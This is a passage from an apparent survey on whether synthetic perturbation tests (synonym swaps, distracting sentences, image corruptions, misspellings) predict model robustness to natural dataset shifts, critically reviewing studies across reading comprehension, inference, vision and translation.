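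Replacing words with synonyms lowered scores by an average of 7.72 points on MMLU and 3.38 F1 points on SQuAD, and changing the word order lowered them by 1.64 and 2.72. On AMEGA, a test of medical advice scored out of 50, the losses were 1.25 points for synonyms and 0.54 for word order. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface wording than on an abstract command of language.

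Another possible explanation for the MMLU result is that the edits changed what some questions test. Kostić and colleagues do not report a human check of the edits. In their example, a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow has the correct option "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory. Llama changed this to "Ladder of necessities", although the instructions told it to leave technical terms alone. A student who knows the theory might work out what the new phrase means, but the question no longer tests quite the same knowledge. On SQuAD, where the instructions protected the answer's exact words, the loss was less than half as large.

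The similar losses across models also suggest a problem with the items. The 11 models that scored above 76% on the original MMLU came from five developers in the United States, France and China and varied widely in size, yet all lost between 8.3 and 9.7 points. Damaged questions would produce such a uniform loss, but so would a weakness that all the models share, and only a human check could distinguish them. The ranking of the models on MMLU hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the two versions. The ranking was less stable on SQuAD, with correlations of 0.93 for synonyms and 0.87 for word order, but most models there had similar scores to begin with.

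Kostić and colleagues found that larger models' scores fell more on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between size and drop) and less on SQuAD (−0.47). The MMLU correlation is partly due to the small models' low starting scores. Two of the smallest scored 13.3% and 25.7% on four-option questions, no better than guessing, so their scores had little room to fall.

### Close variants and repeated tries

*Humanity's First Exam* by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tests models repeatedly on hand-made variants of simple tasks, such as counting objects in a picture or reversing a list. It has 136 families of four prompts, made up of a seed and three variants that change its names, layout or details. The variants keep the same kind of task, but the right answer may change. A prompt qualified only if at least one of several models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once. A family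 stayed in the test only if at least three of four people solved its seed.

Each model answered each prompt six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This chance is 1 for six right answers, 5/15 = ⅓ for five and 1/15 for four. A family's score is the product of these chances over its four prompts, so one wrong answer in 24 lowers it from 1 to ⅓.

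| Model | One try (%) | All variants, repeated tries (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 |

The top five average about 97% on one try and 86% on the stricter measure. Unlike a drop between an original and an edited test, this drop comes mostly from demanding 16 right answers in a row. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors at random, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is higher because the errors cluster on particular prompts. On average, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times and half from prompts that it got wrong only sometimes.

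The variants were about as hard as the seeds, with scores differing by at most 4.5 points across the 12 best models. Editing did not lower scores as it did in GSM-Symbolic, possibly because the seeds were new and no model could have memorised them. Failing one prompt was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in the same family. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three prompts caused few errors.

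Most of the remaining errors involve pictures, which appear in 58% of the prompts. On text-only families, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the stricter measure. In 8% of all wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the question and overlooked the changed detail, as when a prompt alters the key condition of a well-known riddle. This resembles the overstability that Jia and Liang described.

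Kelly and colleagues' figures for people are harder to compare. One person working alone answered 90.8% of the final seeds correctly, fewer than the best models did on one try. Nobody answered the variants or repeated a question, so there is no human score for reliability. After people had solved the seeds, an audit removed 115 of the 251 remaining families because of ambiguous prompts, wrong answers or variants that changed the task, so hand-made edits need as much checking as automatic ones.

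### Older weaknesses in newer models

Models have improved most clearly on arithmetic problems with changed numbers. Current open models solve 97% to 100% of Barker and colleagues' edited MAWPS and MultiArith problems, though they still lose accuracy on the longer GSM8K problems. On the arithmetic and rule-following families of Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 98.3% even on the stricter measure, although every prompt had caused at least one model to fail a few months earlier. Similarly, the machine-made variants in *VeRA* hardly changed average scores on most benchmarks.

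The improvement partly depends on how long a model reasons before it answers. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on the arithmetic and rule-following families fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. Small, cheap models also do much worse. GPT-6 Luna scored 30.0% on these families at its highest setting. A developer who uses such a model, or limits reasoning to save money, may still see failures that are now rare in the best systems.

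A model can also score higher on an edited test because it is better at the task in general. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) gives an early example, in which a BERT model had the best scores on AddSent and AddOneSent, but mostly because it was better at ordinary SQuAD questions. KAR, a model that draws on WordNet, had the smallest gap between ordinary and edited questions. The reason for an improvement may not matter to someone who only wants fewer wrong answers.

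The evidence on synonyms and distracting sentences is less clear. GPT-5-mini's score on MMLU fell 9.3 points when words were replaced with synonyms, but nobody has checked how many questions the edits spoiled. Kostić, Barker, Kodavali, Kelly and their colleagues did not rerun AddSent or TextFooler, so their papers don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do on either.

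## The same models under both kinds of test

A program can edit a test set at almost no cost, while Miller and colleagues had to pay people to write new questions. If a model's score on edited items predicted its score on new datasets, developers could run only the cheaper test. Researchers have checked whether it does by giving the same models both tests.

### Corrupted photographs and new photographs

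The largest check of this kind used images. Taori and colleagues ran 204 models in 213 settings, making about a billion predictions. They measured robustness to corruptions by averaging a model's accuracy over 38 kinds of altered photograph, each at five strengths. They measured robustness to attacks by averaging the accuracy a model lost to four versions of a program that searches for tiny pixel changes that make the model fail. Among models trained for robustness or on extra data, they then checked whether those that did well on these synthetic measures also had high effective robustness on natural test sets. The table gives the correlations for the four dataset shifts.

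| Natural test set | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNetV2, a rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet, objects in varied scenes | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single video frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single video frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

A correlation of 0.24 means that robustness to corruptions accounts for about 6% (0.24²) of the variance in models' robustness on ImageNetV2. Neither synthetic measure would help a developer much in choosing a model for new photographs.

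On the video frames, corruptions account for 27% to 37% of the differences. Taori and colleagues leave the reason open, but the tests may overlap more because ordinary videos contain real blur and compression, which some of the corruptions imitate. Training a network on compressed images also raised its accuracy on YTBB-Robust by 6.3 points, but such gains did not appear consistently on the other natural sets.

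Adversarial training, which teaches a network on images that an attack has altered, improved effective robustness to one kind of natural change. On the two consistency shifts, which score a model by its worst answer among neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points. Resistance to tiny artificial changes seems to help with tiny natural ones. Even so, adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust than the same network with ordinary training.

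An average over 38 corruptions could hide a good predictor, so Taori and colleagues examined each corruption separately. None predicted every natural shift. Brightness and Gaussian blur were better predictors than most on the dataset shifts, but training networks on brightened or blurred images gave no substantial effective robustness to those shifts. Robustness to a synthetic corruption can therefore correlate with natural robustness without causing it.

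### A contrary result on images

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They built three test sets with natural changes in image style, geographic location and camera operation, and found that larger models and synthetic data augmentation (training on altered copies of the training images) can improve robustness to real shifts. Their best example is ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories. Combining two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, cut a standard network's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%. Augmentation helped little on street-view images from other countries.

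Hendrycks and colleagues counted errors on the shifted test, while Taori and colleagues corrected for accuracy on the standard one. This difference does not explain why the two studies disagree, because the augmented model's gain remains after the correction. Taori and colleagues ran the same model through their own analysis and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. Some adversarially trained models also did well on ImageNet-R.

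The choice of natural test matters more. ImageNetV2 repeats the procedure that produced ImageNet, and nobody has a short description of how its photographs differ from ImageNet's. A painting of a dog differs from a photograph of one mainly in texture and style, which image transformations also change. Training on distorted photographs helps with paintings but not with ImageNetV2, and the first result is less surprising than the second.

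The studies also addressed different questions. Hendrycks and colleagues showed that some augmentation helps on some natural shifts. Taori and colleagues showed that an average over many synthetic tests doesn't predict natural robustness in general, but they say explicitly that particular synthetic shifts might. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) supports both findings. It notes that robustness to simulated blur is highly predictive of robustness to real blur, and it found that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others. Synthetic tests still can't fully replace natural ones, because a developer can only learn that a selection predicts some natural shift by first testing models on that shift.

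### SQuAD scores as a predictor

There was much less evidence for text. Wang and colleagues reported the image results in their survey, but wrote that connecting the two kinds of robustness in NLP still needed systematic work. Awadalla and colleagues tested only natural shifts, so their results can't show whether their models would have ranked differently on perturbed questions.

Miller and colleagues ran both kinds of test in an appendix. They tested their SQuAD models on Jia and Liang's AddSent, which scores a model on its worst answer, and AddOneSent, which adds one randomly chosen distracting sentence. For each test, they fitted a straight line to predict a model's score from its SQuAD score. R² again measures how well the line fits.

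| Test | R² for F1 | Typical distance from the line | R² for exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Wikipedia questions | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Reddit | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Amazon | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| AddOneSent | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| AddSent | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

The third column shows how widely scores on the new test spread around the fitted line, as a multiple of the standard deviation of the models' SQuAD scores. It is calculated here from the published slopes and R² values as slope × √((1 − R²) / R²). For AddSent, with a slope of 1.51 and an R² of 0.73, this gives 1.51 × √(0.27 / 0.73) ≈ 0.92, about twice the value for Amazon reviews and ten times that for new Wikipedia questions.

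A model's score on Amazon reviews is therefore lower than its SQuAD score but mostly predictable from it. Two models with equal SQuAD scores will do about equally well on the reviews, but their scores may differ by several points when a distracting sentence is added. The search for the worst sentence isn't the main cause of these differences, because they are nearly as large on AddOneSent, which involves no search.

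Some of the scatter may be noise. Jia and Liang's tests have 1,000 questions, about a tenth as many as each new test set. If a model scores around 60 and most questions earn either 0 or 100, its score on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points (49 / √1,000). The SQuAD scores in the testbed run from the 70s to 95, so a distance of 0.92 standard deviations is probably more than 1.5 points, and most of the scatter would then reflect real differences between models.

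The contrast is weaker under exact match, the stricter measure, which gives credit only for answers identical to a reference answer. R² is then 0.83 for the New York Times and 0.80 for AddOneSent. With both scores on the probit scale, it is 0.82 for the New York Times and 0.81 for AddSent. One cause may be XLNet, the best model on SQuAD, which lost about 40 exact-match points on the New York Times. That drop alone would have worsened the fit.

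The appendix compares each test with SQuAD but not the tests with each other, so it doesn't directly show whether AddSent predicts performance on reviews. However, SQuAD scores already account for 89% of the variation on Amazon reviews, so adding AddSent scores could explain at most the remaining 11%. The ordinary SQuAD leaderboard would have been a better guide to how these models rank on reviews than the adversarial test.

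### Nineteen models on new datasets, challenge sets and attacks

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, covered more tasks. They collected the pairs of training and test sets that 177 papers on robustness had used between 2020 and 2022. After filtering, 101 pairs remained, built from 13 training sets. They fine-tuned 19 models on these sets, from a T5 with 60 million parameters to an OPT model with 13 billion, and averaged the results of three training runs.

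Some new datasets no longer cause much trouble. For 14 pairs, at least one model scored above 90% on its home test set and lost at most 3 points on the new one. Gupta and colleagues advise against using these pairs to study robustness any further. (One robust model out of 19 is enough to put a pair on the list, so it doesn't follow that a typical model does well on it.)

The models did worse on CheckList, which uses batches of simple items. They had been trained to tell whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. All 19 scored above 89% on the ordinary test, but average accuracy on the CheckList tests was as low as 51%, for the smallest OPT model. On seven of the 53 tests, no model scored above 60%. Larger models generally did better, but on several tests accuracy fell by 10% from one model size to the next. Two newer models with 13 billion parameters, Llama 2 and TüLU 2,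 did no better than the 11-billion-parameter T5.

The CheckList failures come from a task in which new datasets also cause failures. If the results aren't sorted by task, comparing these failures with the 14 easy pairs can seem to show that models handle new datasets and fail on artificial items.

| Task | New datasets | Challenge sets (best accurate model) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | Few still cause large drops | 95.7% on edited film reviews |
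| Natural language inference | Small drops from MNLI to SNLI, large ones to DNLI | 70.3% on one part of HANS, 49.6% on the hardest part of ANLI |
| Spotting paraphrases | Almost all cause large drops | 50.9% on PAWS-QQP |
| Reading comprehension | No model above 90 F1 keeps its score | 84.1 F1 on AddSent, 66.6 on NewsQA |

The last column gives the best scores among models that reached at least 85% on test data from their training dataset. Sentiment classifiers do well on both kinds of test, while paraphrase and reading-comprehension models do badly on both. The results differ mainly on natural language inference, where a model can move from one ordinary dataset to another without much loss and still fail on sentence pairs designed so that its shortcuts give wrong answers. Better training data may help. A T5 model trained on WANLI, which Gupta and colleagues consider a higher-quality dataset,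 scored only 78.3% on that dataset's own test data but still did well on every part of HANS.

In reading comprehension, the best model on the new dataset, NewsQA, lost 24.9 F1 points, while the best on AddSent, which adds a distracting sentence, lost 9.7. NewsQA's difficulty explains part of this gap, since people also score 10 points lower on it than on SQuAD. The best AddSent score, 84.1, is higher than the 79.5 that Jia and Liang measured for people under the same worst-answer rule, so by 2023 the distracting sentences had become much less effective against strong fine-tuned models.

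The same comparison included two sets of reworded SQuAD questions. The best model lost 1.4 points on ordinary paraphrases, while the best one lost 8.1 points on paraphrases that people had written to mislead a model. Both sets are artificial edits of old items, so artificiality alone cannot explain the difference, which suggests that the intent to mislead made the second set harder.

Gupta and colleagues also ran five automatic attacks, including TextFooler, and counted successes more strictly than usual. In their definition, an attack on a correctly classified text succeeds only if three conditions hold:

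- the edit flips the model's prediction,
- the right answer stays the same, according to GPT-4, and
- a separate classifier, trained to spot texts altered by TextFooler, lets the edited text through.

Under the usual definition, TextFooler succeeded on 94.9% of inference items against a GPT-2 model with 1.6 billion parameters. Under the stricter one, it succeeded on 6%. The stricter definition's third condition tests the model with a filter in front of it. The second condition, that the right answer stay the same, is more relevant to the model itself. On inference, TextFooler and two other attacks changed the right answer in about 40% of cases, which would lower the 94.9% to roughly 57% (94.9 × 0.6). That figure is uncertain because GPT-4, which judged the answers, has an estimated error rate of 10% to 20%. Changed answers therefore explain part of the fall, and the filter, which had been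 trained on TextFooler, explains the rest.

### Real edits to old passages

All the comparisons so far set artificially changed old items against natural new ones, so the items differ both in whether they are natural and in whether they are new. The next two studies each vary only one of these factors. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, kept the old items but used natural changes, taken from Wikipedia's revision history.

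The procedure starts from reading-comprehension datasets whose passages come from Wikipedia. For each article, a program compares every revision with the one before and keeps the pairs of paragraphs that an editor modified. When the older paragraph in a pair matches a passage in the dataset, the program replaces that passage with the newer version and leaves the questions and reference answers unchanged. A passage stays in the test only if the new text still contains all the reference answers to at least one question.

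On SQuAD, these edits lowered the F1 scores of sixteen fine-tuned encoder-only models, including BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, by only 0.2% to 1.0%. On SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions, the loss was at most 1.5% overall and 3.1% on the answerable questions alone. Larger language models that answered from a prompt mostly lost less than 1.4%, but Falcon-7B lost 5.4%. By comparison, the best reading-comprehension model of Gupta and colleagues lost 8.8 points when a single random sentence from AddOneSent was added to the passage.

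Wu and colleagues examined the SQuAD 2.0 questions that at least one encoder-only model had answered correctly before the edit and wrongly after it. The purpose of the edit made no visible difference. Improvements to the wording caused failures, and vandalism sometimes led a model to the right answer. Failures were more common when the edit changed the sentence containing the answer. That sentence was unchanged in 71.5% of the answerable questions that all the models kept getting right, but in only 34.5% of those that some model began to get wrong. This probably explains part of the gap between real edits and AddOneSent. Jia and Liang wrote every distracting sentence to resemble its question, while Wikipedia editors have never seen the question and usually change text unrelated to it.

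Editors occasionally create a similar trap by accident. One paragraph lists notable business alumni of the University of Chicago, including Jon Corzine, a former chief executive of Goldman Sachs. A later version adds nine names, among them Jon Winkelreid, a former chief operating officer of Goldman Sachs. When asked which Goldman Sachs CEO was an alumnus, GPT-3.5 answered "Jon Corzine" on the old paragraph and "Jon Winkelreid" on the new one.

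Real edits also invalidate a smaller share of test items than automatic attacks do. Human annotators could still find the right answer in 86% of the 210 edited passages that had caused models to fail. Chen and colleagues found that fewer than a third of the attacked texts they checked were valid, though their criteria were different.

### Do the answers stay right on DROP?

The losses were larger on seven other datasets. The table gives the average change for 13 language models, as a percentage of their original score. An answer counted as correct if it contained one of the reference answers.

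| Dataset | Average change after real edits |
| --- | --- |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | −3.9% |
| HotpotQA, questions that combine several paragraphs | −4.7% |
| TyDi QA, questions by people who had not seen the answer | −8.6% |
| Three AdversarialQA sets, questions written to fool a model | −11.0% to −12.7% |
| DROP, questions that need counting or arithmetic | −22.2% |

Wu and colleagues take the DROP result as a sign that natural edits seriously impair numerical reasoning. Another explanation is that the edits changed the right answers. The filter only checks that the old answer still occurs somewhere in the new passage. This is a reasonable safeguard for SQuAD, where an answer such as "John Elway" rarely occurs by chance, but many DROP answers are small numbers. For example, a passage might describe two touchdowns and mention a 2-yard run, with a question asking how many touchdowns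 there were. If an editor adds a third touchdown that the article had left out, the right answer becomes 3, but "2" is still in the passage. The question therefore passes the filter, and a model that answers 3 is marked wrong under the old key.

The human validity check covered only SQuAD 2.0, so nobody has counted how often this happens. Results on DROP also vary widely, from a loss of 7.8% for one 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 43.2% for a smaller one, possibly because few questions were left to average over. The filter gives no protection on BoolQ, because "true" and "false" are not answers one can look up in a passage.

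The AdversarialQA sets are better evidence that natural edits can hurt performance, since their answers are stretches of text, as in SQuAD. Both use Wikipedia passages and the same kind of edits, but people wrote the AdversarialQA questions while trying to make a model fail. A small change is more likely to cause an error on a question that a model only just answers correctly.

### Artificial questions that rank methods like human ones

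By contrast, in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) used new items, some of them artificial, to test whether different benchmarks agree on which ways of building a question-answering system are best. They took 20 approaches from 2016 to 2020, each a network design together with a way of training it. Ten learn from the benchmark's examples alone, and ten start from a pre-trained model such as BERT. They trained and tested each approach on each of 32 benchmarks.

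Two benchmarks have high concurrence if they rank the approaches similarly. Concurrence is the correlation, over the 20 approaches, between the scores they get when trained and tested on one benchmark and the scores they get when trained and tested on the other. Liu and colleagues used both Pearson correlation and Kendall's τ, which depends only on the order of the scores. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of approaches that the two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Liu and colleagues treat a τ above 0.8 as high. Twenty approaches make 190 pairs, so at τ = 0.8 the benchmarks agree on the order of 171 pairs and disagree on 19.

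Human-written benchmarks mostly agreed with SQuAD, with τ values of 0.94 for QAMR, 0.92 for HotpotQA, 0.87 for NewsQA, 0.84 for Natural Questions and 0.77 for DROP. Several benchmarks whose questions a program made by blanking out a word in an existing text agreed with it about as closely. The two versions of the Children's Book Test scored 0.85 and 0.88, LAMBADA 0.85, CNN 0.82 and ReCoRD 0.79.

Part of this agreement is easy to achieve, because every pre-trained approach beats every non-pre-trained one on SQuAD. Suppose a benchmark also ranked all the pre-trained approaches above the others but ordered the approaches within each group at random. It would match SQuAD's order on all 100 pairs between the groups and on about half of the 90 pairs within them, which gives a τ of about 0.53. To reach 0.8, it must also match SQuAD's order on about 71 of those 90 pairs.

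To find out how artificial a benchmark can be, Liu and colleagues tried ones with no natural language at all:

- The bAbI tasks, which a program writes from a simulated toy world, had low concurrence with SQuAD. Most approaches either solved a task almost perfectly or scored near chance, which leaves little to rank.
- FuzzySyntheticQA uses passages of 150 random words. Each question is a garbled copy of part of the passage with a word missing, so the task is to find the part that matches best. Concurrence with SQuAD was high among the approaches without pre-training and low among the pre-trained ones. Using real Wikipedia passages did not fix this (τ was −0.19 for the pre-trained approaches).
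- WikidataSyntheticQA strings together facts from the database Wikidata, such as "Mae Jemison birthplace Decatur". The questions use other names for the same things and sometimes reverse a relation or put a general term in place of a specific one. "Human XXXXX The River City", for example, has the answer "birthplace". Concurrence was high for both groups of approaches.

Their explanation is that a benchmark agrees with human-written ones when it requires some of the same skills, such as matching similar words or recognising a paraphrase. FuzzySyntheticQA requires only word matching, and pre-training doesn't help with that. On this evidence, a benchmark can rank methods correctly even if its text is unnatural, which is a problem for any argument that a test's results don't generalise just because the test is artificial.

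Concurrence doesn't measure robustness. Each approach was trained on the same benchmark it was tested on, so no system was tested under a shift. A system trained on SQuAD can still do badly on NewsQA even though the same methods do best on both. An artificial benchmark of the right kind can therefore help someone choose between two training methods, but concurrence doesn't show how a SQuAD-trained system will handle kettle reviews.

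### Items chosen because a model failed

ReCoRD has the lowest τ of the five fill-in-the-blank benchmarks because it excludes every question that SAN, a strong model without pre-training, answered correctly. Its ranking of approaches weaker than SAN correlates little with SQuAD's, but the two rankings agree well for stronger approaches.

ImageNet-A, the set of photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, produces the same pattern. Taori and colleagues found that networks with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, which is 0.5% with 200 categories. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra percentage point on ImageNet brings at least 8 on ImageNet-A. They mention a similar case in NLP. When SWAG, a filtered test of common-sense inference, came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later BERT scored 86%. A filtered test can therefore be hard only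 for models like the one used to filter it.

The same caution applies to the most striking figures of Wu and colleagues. Because real edits lowered scores so little on the full SQuAD sets, they built two smaller sets from the questions their encoder-only models had failed. They also labelled the newer version of a passage "original" and the older one "perturbed" if more models succeeded on the newer version and failed on the older one than the reverse. Every model did worse on the perturbed text in these sets. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on the set from SQuAD 1.1, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters fell from 87.6% to 73.9%.

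This shows that models with different designs tend to fail on the same edited questions. It doesn't show how much a Wikipedia edit usually hurts performance, because pairs in which the edit helped were either reversed or left out of the set. The set also has only 234 questions, so GPT-4o's loss amounts to 17 questions.

The selection matters even more for the retraining experiment. Wu and colleagues added about 5,300 passages with real edits, along with their questions, to the training data and fine-tuned six encoder-only models again. The table gives F1 scores for three of these models on the set from SQuAD 1.1.

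| Model | Original passages, before → after retraining | Edited passages, before → after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT | 70.5 → 63.4 | 47.6 → 51.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.2 → 87.2 | 79.5 → 76.5 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.5 → 91.8 | 78.5 → 81.5 |

Across both sets and all six models, scores rose on the edited passages in 10 of 12 cases and fell on the original passages in 10 of 12. Wu and colleagues conclude that training on natural edits generally makes models more robust to them but lowers their scores somewhat on unedited text.

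But one would expect this pattern even if retraining taught the models nothing. Suppose a model gets each of a set of borderline questions right half the time, depending on the random numbers used in its training, and someone collects the questions it happened to answer correctly on the original passage and wrongly on the edited one. The model scores 100% on the originals and 0% on the edited passages. After retraining with different random numbers, it will score about 50% on both, as if it had become more robust but worse at ordinary reading. The real effect must be milder, because the set combines the failures of 16 models and not all of those failures were luck. Retraining the same models on ordinary SQuAD data with a new random seed would show how large the effect is.

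Retraining on synthetic edits also improved the models' handling of real Wikipedia edits, in some cases by more than retraining on real edits did. Wu and colleagues retrained the models on each of 13 kinds of synthetic edit, including swapped letters, simulated scanning errors, deleted words and synonym substitutions. Belinkov and Bisk had found no such benefit in machine translation. However, Wu and colleagues again tested the models on the questions that earlier versions had failed, so the gain from synthetic edits needs the same control.

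## Training on one kind of change and testing on the other

Correlations between scores can mislead. Two tests may rank models alike only because better pre-trained models do better on everything, or differently only because one test is small and noisy. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by changing one model's training data and measuring the effect on each score. If tests with edited items and tests on new datasets measure a single ability, training that raises one score should raise the other.

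A gain that carries over is good evidence that the tests share something. A gain that doesn't is harder to interpret, because the model may only have learned the pattern of the edit, as a pupil can learn the form of an exam. The two tests could still agree about models that had never trained on such edits. But a developer who had trained on them could no longer use the edited test to predict the other score. Extra data of almost any kind also tends to help, so the fairest comparison is with a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples. (The training methods RXF and FreeLB had already brought no gain on new datasets in the tests by Awadalla and colleagues.)

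### Questions written to fool a model

In adversarial data collection, a crowdworker tries to write questions that a model gets wrong, and sees the model's answer to each one immediately. Researchers hope that training on these questions will fill gaps in what the model has learned. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), annotators wrote inference items against a model over three rounds, and training on those items gave the best scores of the time on existing inference benchmarks. But adversarial and ordinary datasets usually also differ in their workers, passages and pay, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of trying to fool a model.

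*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) removed these differences by assigning workers to groups at random. Of the 984 people who took part, 741 wrote questions. One group tried to fool a BERT model, another tried to fool an ELECTRA model, and a third wrote ordinary questions without a model. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages, taken from the openings of Wikipedia articles. Workers earned $0.75 for writing five questions about a passage, and those with a model earned another $0.15 for each question on which its answer scored below 40 F1.

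The researchers then built three matched training sets of about 11,300 questions each. For example, if two of the five adversarial questions about a passage had fooled BERT, those two went into the first set, two picked at random from the five went into the second, and two ordinary questions about the same passage went into the third. The second set represents what people write when they try to fool a model, whether or not they succeed.

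The researchers fine-tuned three models on each set and tested them on three earlier adversarial sets, written to fool BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, and on 12 datasets from the MRQA competition. The table gives exact-match scores, averaged for this report from the published results.

| Fine-tuned model | Test | Ordinary questions | Adversarial questions, random sample | Only questions that fooled BERT |
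| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 3 adversarial sets | 17.7 | 19.5 | 16.9 |
| BERT | 12 MRQA datasets | 33.2 | 30.2 | 23.4 |
| RoBERTa | 3 adversarial sets | 24.3 | 33.5 | 32.8 |
| RoBERTa | 12 MRQA datasets | 43.9 | 42.6 | 38.0 |
| ELECTRA | 3 adversarial sets | 20.6 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| ELECTRA | 12 MRQA datasets | 35.9 | 34.5 | 29.5 |

Training on the random sample of adversarial questions improved all three models on the adversarial sets but lowered their scores on the MRQA datasets by 1.3 to 3.0 points. Training only on the questions that BERT had answered incorrectly lowered MRQA scores by 5.9 to 9.8 points. On 9 of the 12 datasets, BERT scored significantly higher after training on ordinary questions than after training on adversarial ones, and on six of those the difference was more than 10 points. On BioASQ's medical passages, for example, BERT scored 35.1 after training on ordinary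 questions and 23.5 after training on the ones it had answered incorrectly.

The two scores can even move in opposite directions. RoBERTa trained on 23,100 examples from Natural Questions averaged 26.7 on the adversarial sets and 46.6 on MRQA. Adding the 11,300 questions that had fooled BERT raised the adversarial average to 36.9 but lowered the MRQA average to 42.2. Adding the random adversarial sample instead gave 37.0 and 47.0, while adding ordinary questions gave 28.7 and 47.7. Compared with adding ordinary questions, both adversarial additions raised the adversarial average by about eight points, but the random sample lowered the MRQA average by 0.7 points and the questions that had fooled BERT lowered it by 5.5.

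Part of the explanation is that people who try to fool a model ask fewer of the kinds of question it answers well. In development sets of the same size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. The adversarial questions also required numerical reasoning more often. This fits the result for DROP, the main exception among the 12 datasets. DROP's question writers also had to fool a model, and RoBERTa scored 38.1 on it after training on the random adversarial sample, compared with 24.4 after training on ordinary questions.

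Wrong answers in the training data may also have hurt the models. If a worker marks the wrong answer, a model that answers correctly is counted as fooled, so these errors collect among the "successful" questions. Other workers checked only about 20% of the questions. Such errors would help explain why models trained on the random sample did better than models trained on the successful questions, though Kaushik and colleagues attribute the overall pattern more to the process of writing against a model than to success in fooling it.

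They collected one round of questions. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) hypothesises that collecting many rounds, and updating the model along the way, would also help on ordinary data. To test this, the researchers and five invited experts wrote 1,000 inference items that were meant to be hard but were not aimed at any model. This is a suitable test because if attackers fooled the model less often over time, that would show only that the model had adapted to them.

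### Misspellings in translation

Work on machine translation comes closer to synthetic perturbation than adversarial questions do, because it adds errors to existing sentences instead of creating new items. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, gathered real misspellings from Wikipedia's revision history and from language learners' essays. They substituted these for the correct words in the source sentences wherever they had one recorded, which covered about 40% of the words in the German test set. They also made artificial errors, for example by scrambling all the letters of a word or replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard.

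The table shows how well one system translated German into English after different kinds of training. The system builds its representation of each word from the word's letters. The scores are BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely the word sequences in a translation match those in a reference translation.

| Training text | Clean test | Scrambled words | Wrong-key typos | Real errors |
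| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 34.8 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Scrambled words | 33.7 | 33.6 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
| Wrong-key typos | 32.9 | 1.2 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Scrambled words and typos, mixed | 32.0 | 31.6 | 31.2 | 15.6 |
| Real errors | 25.8 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| All three, mixed | 31.3 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

Training on scrambled words raised the score on scrambled words by more than 32 points but the score on real errors by only half a point. Training on any one kind of artificial error also barely helped with the others. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the real German errors and found that 34% were phonetic and 32% were missing letters, neither of which their artificial errors included. The score of 34.6 for training on real errors is probably inflated, because the training and test errors came from the same list of misspellings, which covered only 1,344 German words.

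Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, reached the opposite conclusion on the same translation benchmark, also with real misspellings in the test sentences. With as many real errors as possible in the German test set, a system trained on clean text scored 12.5. Training with artificial errors raised the score to 23.3, recovering half of the loss from misspellings, and lowered the score on clean text by only 0.7. It recovered 28% of the loss in French and 21% in Czech.

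Their training differed in at least four ways:

- They deleted and inserted letters as well as swapping and substituting them.
- They left 60% of words alone and gave each of the four kinds of error a 10% chance. Belinkov and Bisk altered nearly every word that their method could alter.
- They made new errors each time the system went through the training text, where Belinkov and Bisk had made one fixed noisy copy for each kind of error.
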